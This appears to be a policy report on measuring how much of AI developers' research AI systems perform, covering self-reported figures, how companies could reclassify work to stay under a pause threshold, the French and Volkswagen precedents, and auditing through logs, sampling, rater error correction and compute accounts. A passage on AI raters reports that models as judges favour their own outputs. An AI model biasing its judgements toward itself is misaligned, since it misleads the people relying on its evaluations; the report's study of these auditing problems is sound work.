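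Anthropic deliberately picked moments at which the researcher's choice left room for improvement, so these figures do not mean that Claude makes better decisions than researchers 64% of the time. To check whether the judge was biased, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments at which the researcher had already made a strong choice, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The judge therefore did not simply favour other Claude models, but the lower figure also shows how strongly the choice of cases affects the result. To estimate how Claude compares with researchers in general, Anthropic would need a random sample of their decisions.

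### Why the figures can't be compared

Even two developers that used Epoch AI's levels could get different shares for the same work, because they might list different tasks and weight them differently. If each also used its own model as the rater, a gap between their shares could come from the raters rather than the research. Having both models rate the same sample of work from each company would test this. If their ratings of that sample differed by ten points, a ten-point gap between the published shares would be little evidence that the companies' research differed.

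Another approach compares results and ignores who did the work. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that developers share their models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token in text that its developer kept out of training. Lower perplexity means better prediction. On OpenAI's current main test set, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while OpenAI's recent models are below 0.8.

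Perplexity can be calculated without a rater, so two developers could compare their models directly if they tested them on the same text and adjusted for differences in how the models divide it into tokens. It could help outsiders follow the pace of progress, though it can fall because of more computing power as well as better research. It doesn't measure the share of research done by AI, because a model designed by people could have the same perplexity as one designed by AI systems.

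The table sets out the published figures that people are most likely to compare. All of them come from the developers.

| Figure | What it counts | Who or what rated it | What it leaves out | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 26%, August 2026 | Model-development work at level 4 | Claude | AI's part in work at level 3 and below | Evaluators planned |
| Anthropic: over 90%, August 2026 | Model-development work at level 3 or above | Claude | How much of the joint work AI did | Evaluators planned |
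| Anthropic: over 80%, May 2026 | Lines of code merged to production | A system that attributes lines to Claude | Scripts, experimental code and all work other than code | Self-reported |
| Anthropic's leaders: 90% or more | Code, including scripts and experiments | The leaders' own estimate | All work other than code | Self-reported |
| Google: 75%, April 2026 | Code | Google's own count | All work other than code | Self-reported |
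| Anthropic: 76%, May 2026 | Successful Claude Code sessions on the most open-ended tasks | Claude | Successes that needed corrections | Self-reported |
| OpenAI: more than half, September 2026 | Successful agent tasks of four to eight hours in which people intervened | An AI classifier, for success | Failed tasks and work without agents | Self-reported |

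## Why might a developer report too little, or too much?

A developer that calculates its own AI share has an interest in the result. At present it has more to gain from a high figure, but a binding pause threshold would reverse that.

### Reasons to report a high share

Investors and customers may take a report that AI does a large share of a developer's research as proof that the developer's product works. Toner and colleagues note that companies may share information selectively to support a story that attracts investment. In their paper on measurement, Chan and colleagues similarly expect developers with strong test results to publish them for marketing and recruiting, while weak results may go unreported.

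Anthropic published its 80% figure for merged code in June 2026, a week after it confidentially filed to go public. It had just become the most valuable AI developer, at $965 billion. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some observers wondered whether the company was stirring up interest before the share sale.

A high figure can also help a developer argue for a policy. The Next Web reported that the same publication called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause development. The case for such a mechanism is stronger if AI already does much of the research. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had previously accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning that it wanted rules that would slow its rivals. Anthropic rejects the accusation.

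A motive to exaggerate doesn't prove that Anthropic did. Anthropic warned that the growth in merged code overstated the gain in productivity, which a company interested only in hype would have had little reason to do.

### Reasons to report a low share

Suppose a developer has to stop expanding automated research when AI does 50% of its research, and AI already does 53%. If the developer reports 49%, it can keep expanding until the next report. With quarterly reports, it gains three months, which is long enough for a large training run, and perhaps a lead over a rival that reported honestly and stopped. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation "for fear of government intervention".

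Employees may also understate AI's role for their own reasons. Chan and colleagues suggest that researchers might do this to protect their reputations when a survey asks about important decisions. Someone who wants credit for a successful experiment may not mention that an AI system proposed it. The company would then report too low a share of research done by AI, even if no manager intended it.

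Developers' incentives also depend on the design of the rule. If a rule limited how far the share could rise above its first reported value, developers would gain from reporting a high first value, because it would allow them a higher share later. If one developer crossing a threshold obliged all of them to pause, a developer that had fallen behind might want to report a high figure.

Today's voluntary figures are weak evidence of how a developer would report under a binding rule. Publishing the 26% figure did not oblige Anthropic to do anything, but a rule with a 25% threshold would have required it to stop.

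A legal duty could also change who prepares the report. Some former government workers at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe spoke well of developers' willingness to share information informally with agencies. The workshop report warns that strict disclosure requirements could make companies more guarded, for example by giving their legal teams more say. A lawyer deciding whether a borderline task counts as AI-led will probably look for a reason to leave it out.

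### Ways to lower the share without changing the work

A developer near a threshold can change its reported share by reclassifying work, without making up a number. In the invented month, AI led 65 of the 100 tasks. Suppose people had to correct the AI system at least once in 40% of those 65 tasks. If the developer decides that AI does not "lead" a task that needs a correction, 26 tasks no longer count and the share falls from 65% to 39%. The developer is now well below a 50% threshold, although nobody has worked any differently.

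The developer could defend this change by pointing out that Anthropic already uses the stricter standard when it counts successful Claude Code sessions, although Epoch AI's description of level 4 allows for human corrections.

The table applies this change and five others to the invented month, one at a time. The numbers of affected tasks are also invented.

| Change | Effect on the count | AI-led share of tasks |
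|---|---|---|
| Read "leads" more strictly | 26 tasks that people corrected no longer count as AI-led | 39 of 100, or 39% |
| Credit the person who approved the work | 20 tasks that people checked closely count as theirs | 45 of 100, or 45% |
| Move work to product or safety teams | 40 AI-led coding tasks leave the total | 25 of 60, or 42% |
| Move work to contractors or affiliates | 35 AI-led tasks leave the total | 30 of 65, or 46% |
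| Add human tasks | 35 meetings and reviews join the total | 65 of 135, or 48% |
| Leave out unreleased models | 20 tasks led by such a model no longer count as AI-led | 45 of 100, or 45% |

Crediting the approver could have a much larger effect than the table shows. At level 4 a person approves the output by definition, so a developer that always credited the approver would report a share of zero. Chan and colleagues point out that human approval can be perfunctory, in which case a person would get the credit for a single click.

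A developer could make some of these changes by misusing a reasonable distinction. Chan and colleagues would exclude staff who build products on top of existing AI systems from a count of AI researchers, since those staff don't improve the models. But a developer could then label engineers who work on its training code as product staff. Leaving out unreleased models is harder to justify. According to Toner and colleagues, researchers often start using new models before the public can, so the count would miss some of the most capable systems.

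A developer could also combine several small changes. Suppose it relabels 5 borderline tasks as joint work, moves 10 AI-led tasks to a product team and adds 12 human reviews to the total. Any one of these changes alone would leave the share at 58% or higher, but together they would bring it down to 50 of 102 tasks, or 49%.

A developer that wanted to impress investors could use the same methods to overstate AI's share, by counting every task that AI touched as done by AI or by moving human work out of the total.

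### When does misreporting pay?

A company that cares only about money will gain from misreporting unless the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain:

*chance of detection × penalty > gain*

If continuing past the threshold is worth $2 billion to a developer and the chance of detection is 20%, the penalty has to exceed $10 billion to deter the developer. Raising the chance of detection to 50% would lower that minimum to $4 billion, so better checks can substitute for larger fines.

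To penalize a developer, outsiders have to prove that it broke the rule as well as notice a suspicious figure. Suppose they would notice such a figure 20% of the time, but could prove a violation in only half of those cases. The chance of a penalty is then 10%, and the penalty has to exceed $20 billion to deter misreporting. The need for proof makes reclassification attractive, since a developer can present it as an honest reading of an unclear definition.

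The gain could also be much larger than $2 billion, which is about 0.2% of Anthropic's valuation in June 2026. If avoiding a pause preserved 1% of that valuation, the gain would be $9.65 billion. At a 20% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $48 billion to outweigh that gain. The penalty includes lost customers, lost contracts and prison sentences for executives, as well as any statutory fine.

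The calculation assumes that the people in charge know the odds and care mainly about the company's money. Managers who expect to leave before anyone discovers the problem may give the penalty little weight. Others may believe they must stay ahead of a less careful rival, and perhaps no realistic fine would outweigh that belief.

### French firms with 49 employees

French firms report their own employee numbers, and those with 50 or more employees have to set up a works council, establish a profit-sharing scheme and meet several other obligations. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found a bulge in the number of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. It interpreted this mainly as firms staying small to avoid the rules. It estimated that the rules were equivalent to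 a 2.3% tax on labour and cost the economy 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

Many of the firms that reported 49 employees may have had more. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, compared the headcounts firms declared in their tax returns with payroll records, which employers have to file for every worker. The tax form asks for the average of the headcounts at the end of each quarter. When they recalculated that number from the payroll records, the spike at 49 employees disappeared entirely.

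Many firms understated their size even when they had nothing to gain. In data from 2002 to 2015, about half of the firms well below the 50-employee threshold declared fewer employees than their payroll records showed. The proportion rose sharply to about 70% around the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out exactly one, and firms with 51 to leave out exactly two, which brought both declared totals to 49.

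*Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022), a longer study of the same data, found traces of this pattern among firms more than 20 employees over the limit. It also tested whether errors in the payroll records could explain the result. Random errors should have produced a spike in firms at 48 employees that appeared to over-report by exactly one, but the study found none.

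These results suggest that misreporting produced most or all of the clustering. According to the longer study, Garicano and colleagues had argued that employers could not cheat on this declaration. They also reported that their estimates held up when they considered ways to evade the rules. The payroll comparison is strong evidence that employers could and did misreport, though the cost of the rules is a separate dispute.

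Firms also risked little by declaring too few workers. The declared headcount generally did not affect a firm's taxes, so tax inspectors had no reason to check it, and labour inspectors used other definitions of headcount. A local tax introduced in 2010 did depend on a headcount for some firms, but the fine was only 200 euros per missing worker, while the obligations that began at 50 employees cost a typical firm tens of thousands of euros. If that fine had been the only consequence, a typical firm would have saved money by hiding five workers even if it was certain to be caught.

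The declared number still mattered, because it was often the only one that employees and unions could see. Askenazy and colleagues found that the proportion of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared size passed 49, but hardly changed when the real size did. In practice, firms followed the rule according to their declared size, which they could manipulate, rather than the measure set by law.

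A pause threshold could fail in the same way if regulators relied on a developer's own figure for the share of its AI research done by AI. It might be harder to enforce, because counting employees is easier than agreeing on whether AI led a task. Honest mistakes would also make deliberate misreporting harder to prove, as they did in France.

The French researchers could see the pattern because they had payroll records and thousands of firms to compare. Too few developers build the most capable models for outsiders to look for clustering among them, but outsiders could look for it in one company's reports over time. A share that climbed steadily and then stayed at 48% or 49% would be suspicious, although automation might really have slowed.

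### Volkswagen's emissions tests

French firms risked very little, but Volkswagen cheated even though it risked billions of dollars in penalties. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine for stricter US pollution limits in 2006. The project's leaders realised they could not meet the limits and still attract enough buyers, so they decided to cheat with software.

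Official emissions tests put a car on rollers and run it through a published driving pattern. Volkswagen's software turned the emissions controls up when it detected that pattern and down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The company sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem in March 2014 by publishing on-road emissions measurements that differed sharply from the laboratory results. Volkswagen employees then spent more than 18 months telling regulators that the discrepancy had innocent technical causes. The company admitted the cheating in September 2015, as the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported.

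In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion. The Los Angeles Times put the total cost of the scandal at about $21 billion. A prosecutor said the company could have faced fines of $17 billion to $34 billion under sentencing guidelines (Fortune, 2017).

Even a penalty of that size may not deter a company that expects to escape detection. If it foresaw a cost of $21 billion and a 20% chance of being caught, it would still expect to profit from cheating if the gain exceeded $4.2 billion. Volkswagen's managers may have assumed very different odds, or made no such calculation.

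The West Virginia researchers needed only cars and portable equipment to check Volkswagen's results. Outsiders can test a developer's released models in a similar way, but they can't observe its research without access to the company.

A developer could also change how it works while it is being measured. If it knew that raters would examine July's records, its staff could do more work by hand in July and return to their AI systems in August. The reported share of research done by AI would be accurate for July but a poor guide to the rest of the year. Raters could make this harder by sampling months that the developer can't predict.

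### Reasons to report honestly

Chan and colleagues warn that developers might understate automation, but cite no case in which one has. Developers also have a reason to report accurately, since customers and governments could stop trusting a company that files a false report. Anthropic might have more to lose than most, because it presents itself as more safety-conscious than its rivals. But concern for reputation doesn't reliably prevent cheating. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests while marketing its diesel cars as "clean".

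A developer that planned to misreport would also have to worry that its staff might speak out. Many employees of AI developers have already signed the open letter about pacing automated AI development, and Ghaffary reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

But employees can only expose what they know. An engineer sees how much AI does on one team, while the company-wide share depends on definitions and weights that a few people may control. Toner and colleagues add that most whistleblower protections cover illegal conduct, so employees may stay silent about worrying but lawful conduct. A binding rule would help by making false reports illegal, although a favourable reading of a vague definition might still be lawful. At Volkswagen, several executives and engineers allegedly knew about the software for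 years before the road tests exposed the problem.

Companies that sell shares to the public have another reason to be careful, because securities law lets investors and regulators take action over seriously misleading statements. Nolan reported in June 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were both racing to go public that year. The legal risk would probably do more to deter a company from inventing a number than from using a narrow definition that it disclosed.

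Developers have also volunteered figures that many people find alarming. Along with the 26% share, Anthropic disclosed that more than 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at the company at any one time. A company that wanted to hide its automation would be unlikely to publish that, although publishing either figure did not require Anthropic to slow down.

A developer approaching a pause threshold could argue publicly for a higher threshold or a looser definition, without reporting a false number. Anthropic responded similarly to an earlier constraint when it openly dropped its pledge to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone".

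## What can usage logs and work records show?

An outsider checking the share of research that a developer attributes to AI would start with the records the work left behind, and AI systems leave far more of these than people do. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems' extensive logs and written reasoning make their work easier to audit than the same work done by a person. A company can also monitor its AI agents continuously, which would be neither practical nor socially acceptable with staff. A developer's records therefore tend to cover AI's part of the research well but people's part badly, and calculating the AI share requires data on both.

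### What each kind of record can prove

| Record | What it contains | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent transcript | A person's instructions, the agent's replies and the commands it ran | What the person asked for and how often they stepped in | What the person had already decided or did elsewhere |
| Code history | Each accepted change, with its date, its author and sometimes a label for an AI co-author | Which account submitted the code, and when | Who wrote unlabelled code, and whose idea it was |
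| Experiment tracker | The settings, start time, account and results of each run | That the experiment took place and how it turned out | Who chose it, if an agent was using a person's account |
| Ticket | A description of a task and the name of the person responsible | That someone planned the task, and when | Who did the work |
| Chat and documents | Plans, discussions and approvals | That a person knew about a decision or approved it | Spoken conversations, and how carefully the person read before approving |

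Transcripts are the best evidence of how closely people direct AI. Anthropic found from seven months of Claude Code sessions that the share spent on debugging had fallen by nearly half and that people increasingly used the tool for whole tasks, such as deploying code or analysing data. But a large developer has too many transcripts for people to read. Mint reports that a monitor on Anthropic's most-used internal platform analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Both systems screen for dangerous behaviour, so neither shows whether a person or the AI led a task.

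Labels in the code history that name an AI co-author are easier to count, but they are also more likely to be missing. A person can delete the label, or copy code from a chat window, which adds no label.

Chat records can become less informative as automation increases. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's researchers now post less often in one of the main internal channels for asking other teams for technical help. Attendance also fell at several teams' help sessions, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI links the decline to its researchers' growing use of agents. If that is right, conversations that colleagues used to have in chat now take place between a researcher and an agent, and an auditor who relied on chat would see less and less of the research.

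### One result, from idea to merged change

In an invented example, two researchers talk over lunch about why a model learns slowly late in training. They wonder whether the training wastes time on examples the model has already learned, but nobody writes the conversation down.

That afternoon one of them asks an AI agent for ways to speed up late training. The agent lists six, and she tells it to try the fourth, dropping mastered examples earlier. The agent opens a ticket in her name, writes the code, launches twelve runs from her account and recommends the settings from run 7. She talks to her manager on a call and then types "go with 7". The agent submits the code as a pull request, a proposed change that others can review. A colleague approves it and merges it into the shared codebase, with a label naming the agent as co-author.

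Every step after lunch left some record, but the records differ on who is listed. The ticket and the experiment tracker list only the researcher, because the agent was using her name and account. The code history lists the agent as well. From the transcript, the agent appears to have had the idea. The lunch conversation may have been vague, and the agent's list may have given her the idea. But the transcript would be the same if she had settled on the idea at lunch and asked an open question to see whether the agent could suggest anything better.

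The choice of run 7 is just as unclear. "Go with 7" could have followed an hour's argument with the manager or a quick look at the agent's summary. A rater would probably put the whole project at level 4, because the agent turned a high-level request into an approved result with little correction. That rating may be fair for the coding and the runs, but the project depended on the decisions to try the fourth idea and to adopt run 7, and the records don't include the reasons for either.

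A developer could recover some of this by giving the ticket, transcript, runs and pull request the same ID number, so that an auditor can follow one piece of work through all of them. It could also ask researchers to note who proposed an idea when they open the ticket. They might still get this wrong, but they would be writing before anyone knew whether the project would succeed or be sampled for an audit.

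### From a sample to a share

Rating every piece of work would be slow, so an auditor would draw some at random from a complete list. If a rater judges that AI led 104 of 400 items, the share is 26%. The 95% margin of error comes from a standard formula, where *p* is the share and *n* the number of items:

*margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)*

For a share of 26% in a sample of 400 items, the margin of error is about 4.3 percentage points, so the share among all items is probably between 22% and 30%. That is clearly below a 50% threshold, but it could be above or below a 25% threshold. Quadrupling the sample to 1,600 items would halve the margin.

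The formula assumes that each item is a separate random draw. An auditor might find it easier to pick 40 projects and rate 10 items from each, but items from the same project tend to be similar, so each adds less information. If the correlation between items in a project were 0.3, a moderate level, those 400 items would give only as much information as about 108 independent ones, and the margin of error would nearly double to about 8 points.

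### When the rater is wrong

Two numbers describe how often a rater gets the answer right. Sensitivity is the proportion of truly AI-led items that the rater labels as AI-led. Specificity is the proportion of all other items that the rater correctly labels as not AI-led. If both are known, an auditor can correct the observed share:

*true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

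Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. The table shows the correction for an observed share of 26%, using hypothetical error rates.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed share | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 26% | 23% |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 26% | 10% |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 26% | 38% |

A rater that is right four times out of five can label 26% of items as AI-led when the true share is 10%. Suppose AI led 100 of 1,000 items. The rater correctly labels 80 of them as AI-led and wrongly labels a fifth of the other 900, or 180 items, as AI-led too. The total is 260 items, or 26%, and more than two thirds of those labels are wrong. With a specificity of 0.74, the rater would label 26% of items as AI-led even if AI had led none.

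The correction also widens the margin of error, because it divides the margin by the same number as the share. For the rater in the first row, the margin grows from 4.3 points to about 6.1. An auditor with 400 items could then say only that the true share was probably between 17% and 29%, assuming the error rates were exactly right.

Comparisons over time can also mislead, because a developer may use a newer model as the rater each time. Suppose AI leads 30% of the work in both February and August, and specificity stays at 0.95. If sensitivity rises from 0.60 to 0.80 because the new model detects AI-led work better, the reported share rises from 21.5% to 27.5%. It would cross a 25% threshold without any change in the developer's research. The developer could guard against this by having the new model rate February's sample too.

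### How reliable are AI raters?

Research on AI models as judges has mostly tested whether they can pick the better of two answers, which is a different task from deciding who led a piece of work. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. GPT-4 and an early version of Claude also seemed to rate their own answers more favourably than people did, though there was too little data to be sure. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found stronger evidence of this bias in models that summarised news articles. The better a model became at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them.

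These models were much weaker than today's, and any bias could go in a different direction when a model assigns credit. A model that rates another model's work highly might give it too much credit. It might also give too much credit to the person, whose instructions and approvals appear throughout the transcript. In Anthropic's own check on research decisions, the judge mostly preferred the researcher where the researcher had chosen well. That is mildly reassuring, but this check, too, tested judgements of quality rather than credit.

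An auditor could test for this bias by swapping the names in a set of records, so that the person appears to have done the agent's work and vice versa. A rater that assigns credit properly should give the same work the same credit under either name. A rater that kept crediting whichever party was named "Claude" would be biased, and the size of the effect would be easy to measure.

Raters also can't decide some cases. When OpenAI measured how often its agents succeeded, it left out the tasks whose outcome its AI classifier labeled uncertain. Suppose that 50 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain. Leaving out the uncertain tasks gives a success rate of 71%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. An estimate of AI's share of research could be wrong in the same way if raters skipped the joint work between humans and AI that was hardest to judge.

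The best way to estimate an AI model's sensitivity and specificity as a rater is blind human re-rating. An auditor would draw a few hundred of the items the model rated and have two people who know AI research rate each item again. Neither person would see the model's rating or the other person's. A third person would settle disagreements, and the auditor would compare the model's ratings with the final human ratings. If the two people often disagreed about whether AI led a task, the definition of an AI-led task would need more work before anyone could call the model wrong.

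Re-rating also needs a large sample. If people re-rated 400 items, about 300 might be ones that AI did not lead. An estimated specificity of 0.90 would then have a margin of error of more than three percentage points. With a sensitivity of 0.80, raising the specificity from 0.87 to 0.93 raises the corrected share from 19% to 26%. A few thousand human ratings would reduce that uncertainty. They would take a lot of expert time, but a company of Anthropic's size could pay for it.

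### Why volume misleads

Counting what the logs contain is simpler than using the rater, but the result depends heavily on what is counted. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, comparing each person who adopted an AI coding tool with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier. People who had adopted every kind of tool, up to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved bundles of changes to the code). But they worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases (finished versions that people can install).

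Those results give a rough AI share, which the study does not calculate, if AI is credited with all the extra output and people with as much as they produced before.

| What is counted | Output after adoption | Implied AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much | 94% |
| Commits | 2.8 times | 64% |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | 60% |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | 33% |
| Releases | 1.3 times | 23% |

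The same people using the same tools would be far above a 50% threshold by lines of code and far below it by releases. The calculation gives AI no credit for work it took over from people, so the true shares could be higher. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents on GitHub, reports that commits made with an agent's help are larger than those people make alone, so AI's share of lines will tend to be higher than its share of commits.

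Demirer and colleagues attribute the falling effect to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing code. They estimate that AI output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 (at zero, neither could replace the other). In a simple version of their model, where the two inputs begin with equal weight, an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only about a quarter unless people also did more.

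The study is observational and doesn't cover companies' private software, which includes most of an AI developer's research code. The ratios at such a company could be quite different. In four app marketplaces, the study also found more new apps but no increase in their total use, so even the number of releases may overstate how much useful work was added.

Counting time has a similar problem. OpenAI says that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. If an hour of agent time counted the same as an hour of a researcher's time, the AI share would be 76%. But several agents can try the same thing at once, and OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produced.

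### Missing records

Even a perfect rater would get the AI-led share of research wrong if the list of work was incomplete. OpenAI says its agent figures cover "most, but not all, usage", because its researchers' tools change so quickly. Suppose a developer's research takes 1,000 hours and AI leads 360 of them, so the correct share is 36%, but 100 of those 360 hours involve a tool that keeps no log. If the results of those 100 hours appear elsewhere under a researcher's name, the hours are credited to the researcher and the measured share is 26%. If the results leave no trace, the hours are also missing from the total, and the measured share is 260 of 900 hours, or 29%.

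Missing records of human work make AI's share look larger. If the tool did keep a log but nobody recorded 200 of the 640 human hours, which went on reading, thinking and talking, the measured share would be 360 of 800 hours, or 45%, instead of 36%. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged a version of this gap in its June Economic Index report, writing that it had previously lacked visibility into Claude's effects outside user sessions, and started a survey in response.

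An auditor can look for gaps in the logs by comparing records that the developer keeps for different purposes. The amount of agent-generated text in the transcripts should roughly match the amount that the company's servers produced for internal users. The auditor could also pick 200 merged changes labeled as AI work and look for the transcript of the session that produced each one. If 30 had no transcript, the log would be missing about 15% of AI-labeled changes, and the auditor could ask which tools produced those 30. This sampling check would miss AI work that had neither a label nor a transcript, which is the easiest kind to hide.

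### Fixing the records in advance

A developer could also edit its records before an auditor arrives. A cryptographic commitment lets the auditor detect such edits without requiring the developer to reveal the records in advance. Each day the developer runs its records through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters, and deposits the string with an outside body. Changing one letter of the file would produce a different string, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the string. An auditor who receives the file months later repeats the calculation and checks that the strings match.

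The developer can deposit one string for all its records instead of one for each. To make it, the developer hashes the records' strings in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one string is left. With a million records, it can prove that a particular record was among them by revealing about 20 of the intermediate strings. If it also numbers its records in order, deleting one will leave a visible gap in the numbering.

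A commitment proves only that the records have not changed since the deposit. They could already have been false or incomplete then, so the auditor should choose the sample, and should do so after the deposit. A developer that knew in advance which 400 items the auditor would read could tidy up only those before depositing the records.

Random sampling makes large-scale falsification risky. To lower the reported share of items done by AI from 53% to 49%, a developer would have to falsify at least 4% of all items. If an auditor checks 400 random items against other records and recognises only one in ten of the false ones, the chance of finding at least one is about 80%. One false record could be an honest mistake, so the auditor would need to sample more items before accusing anyone. Sampling would not detect a narrow definition that the developer applies consistently, because every record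 would be accurate under that definition.

### Protecting privacy and secrets

Transcripts and chat messages contain trade secrets and employees' private remarks, so a developer has legitimate reasons not to hand them all over. Epoch AI suggests sorting internal usage logs by research task, much as Anthropic's Clio system sorts customers' conversations. AI models summarise the conversations without identifying details and group similar summaries. Analysts see each group's description and size, and the system drops groups too small to protect people's anonymity. Anthropic (2026) says a privacy-preserving method lets it study how people use both its chat product and its API.

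Applied to research logs, this approach could show that agents were spending more of their time choosing experiments, without revealing which ones. But an auditor who saw only the groups could not tell whether a rater had put a particular task at the right level. Dropping small groups might also remove decisions about what to train, which are rare but among the most important to check.

An auditor would therefore need to read some records in full. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive measurements with only a few parties, such as outside auditors or key government officials. If the access that Anthropic plans to give its outside evaluators includes the raw records, the evaluators could draw their own sample, read it inside the company and publish only the ratings and error rates.

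## What can accounts of computing power and spending show?

An auditor can also look at what AI agents cost to run, since they need computing power that someone has to pay for whether or not transcripts of their work survive. A developer's computing accounts show how much computing power goes to training new models, running experiments, its own AI agents and its customers. Its financial accounts show how much of its research spending goes to computing and how much to salaries.

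### Two metrics

In their paper on measurement, Chan and colleagues propose a metric for each set of accounts. The "distribution of compute usage" is how much computing goes to each activity, from early training to serving customers. The most relevant entry is internal inference, the running of finished models for the company's own staff, including as coding and research agents. If internal inference grows faster than inference for customers, AI may be doing more of the research, but if both grow at the same rate, the company may just be getting bigger.

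Internal inference, or its ratio to customer use, can also change while agents do the same amount of research. Suppose agents use 6% of a developer's computing power and customers use 30%, a ratio of one to five. If a popular product doubles customer use, the ratio falls to one to ten. A more efficient model could let agents do the same research with half the computing power. Developers may also categorize their computing differently, which would make comparisons between them unreliable.

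The second metric is the capital share of research spending:

*capital share = computing costs for research ÷ total research costs, including salaries*

The capital share should rise as a company shifts work from researchers to AI systems. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three developers, using press reports for Anthropic and stock market filings for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Dividing each company's spending on research computing by the sum of that spending and its staff costs gives a rough capital share.

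| Developer | Research computing | Staff | Rough capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.9 billion, including other costs | 59% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 75% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 72% |

All three companies would have exceeded a 50% threshold for capital share in 2025, but by Anthropic's own index, AI still led under 1% of the work in February 2026. The capital share was high because training and experiments are expensive, whether people or AI design them.

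Changes in the capital share are also hard to interpret. Chan and colleagues note that the share can rise because of larger training runs, wasted computing or higher prices. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports, for example, that Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on short-term computing contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones.

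Suppose a developer spends $6 billion on research computing and $2 billion on research salaries. Its capital share, the portion of this spending that goes to computing, is 75%. If the price of a third of its computing doubles, the share rises to 80% without any increase in automation. If the developer instead doubles its spending on internal agents from $100 million to $200 million, the share rises only to 75.3%, even though the agents might be doing twice as much research. Higher salaries would lower the share. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, so salaries could well rise while AI takes on more of the work.

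### What the published accounts combine

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing contains the most detailed accounts of any leading US developer so far. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion of that, and free access to Claude cost at most an estimated $640 million. Anthropic did not break down the remaining $5.93 billion or more, which covered training, research and Claude's work inside the company.

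An outsider can conclude that Anthropic's internal agents cost less than about $6.6 billion in those six months, but they could have cost a small fraction of that. Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides the cost.

Growth in total computing costs can also be mistaken for a shift from people to machines. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that the company's computing and infrastructure costs for the first nine months of 2026 were more than four times those of a year earlier, while its headcount was about 2.7 times its earlier level. But revenue grew about thirteenfold, so much of the extra computing may have gone to customers.

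Accounting conventions can change the figures too. Reports of OpenAI's 2024 spending included $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing, but the company was spreading the cost of research computing over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which doubled the research figure to $2 billion and gave a total of $5 billion. Assuming three years would have given a total of $6 billion. Epoch AI also notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes training from research.

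### OpenAI's agents by the hour and by the dollar

OpenAI has published figures for internal agents specifically. The ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August 2026 followed a rapid rise, since the agents' total running time had been below the researchers' working time until June. The ratio gives an AI share of 76% only if an agent hour is worth as much as a human hour:

| Value of one agent hour | Calculation | AI share |
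|---|---|---|
| One human hour | 3.1 ÷ 4.1 | 76% |
| About a third of a human hour | 1 ÷ 2 | 50% |
| A tenth of a human hour | 0.31 ÷ 1.31 | 24% |

A company with a 50% threshold would have to stop if an agent hour were worth more than about a third of a human hour, but OpenAI has not published an estimate of an agent hour's value. The value probably varies by task. In an hour, an agent may write code that would take a person a day, or it may spend the night monitoring a training run that has no failures. OpenAI reports that monitoring runs was one of the uses that grew most noticeably between January and August.

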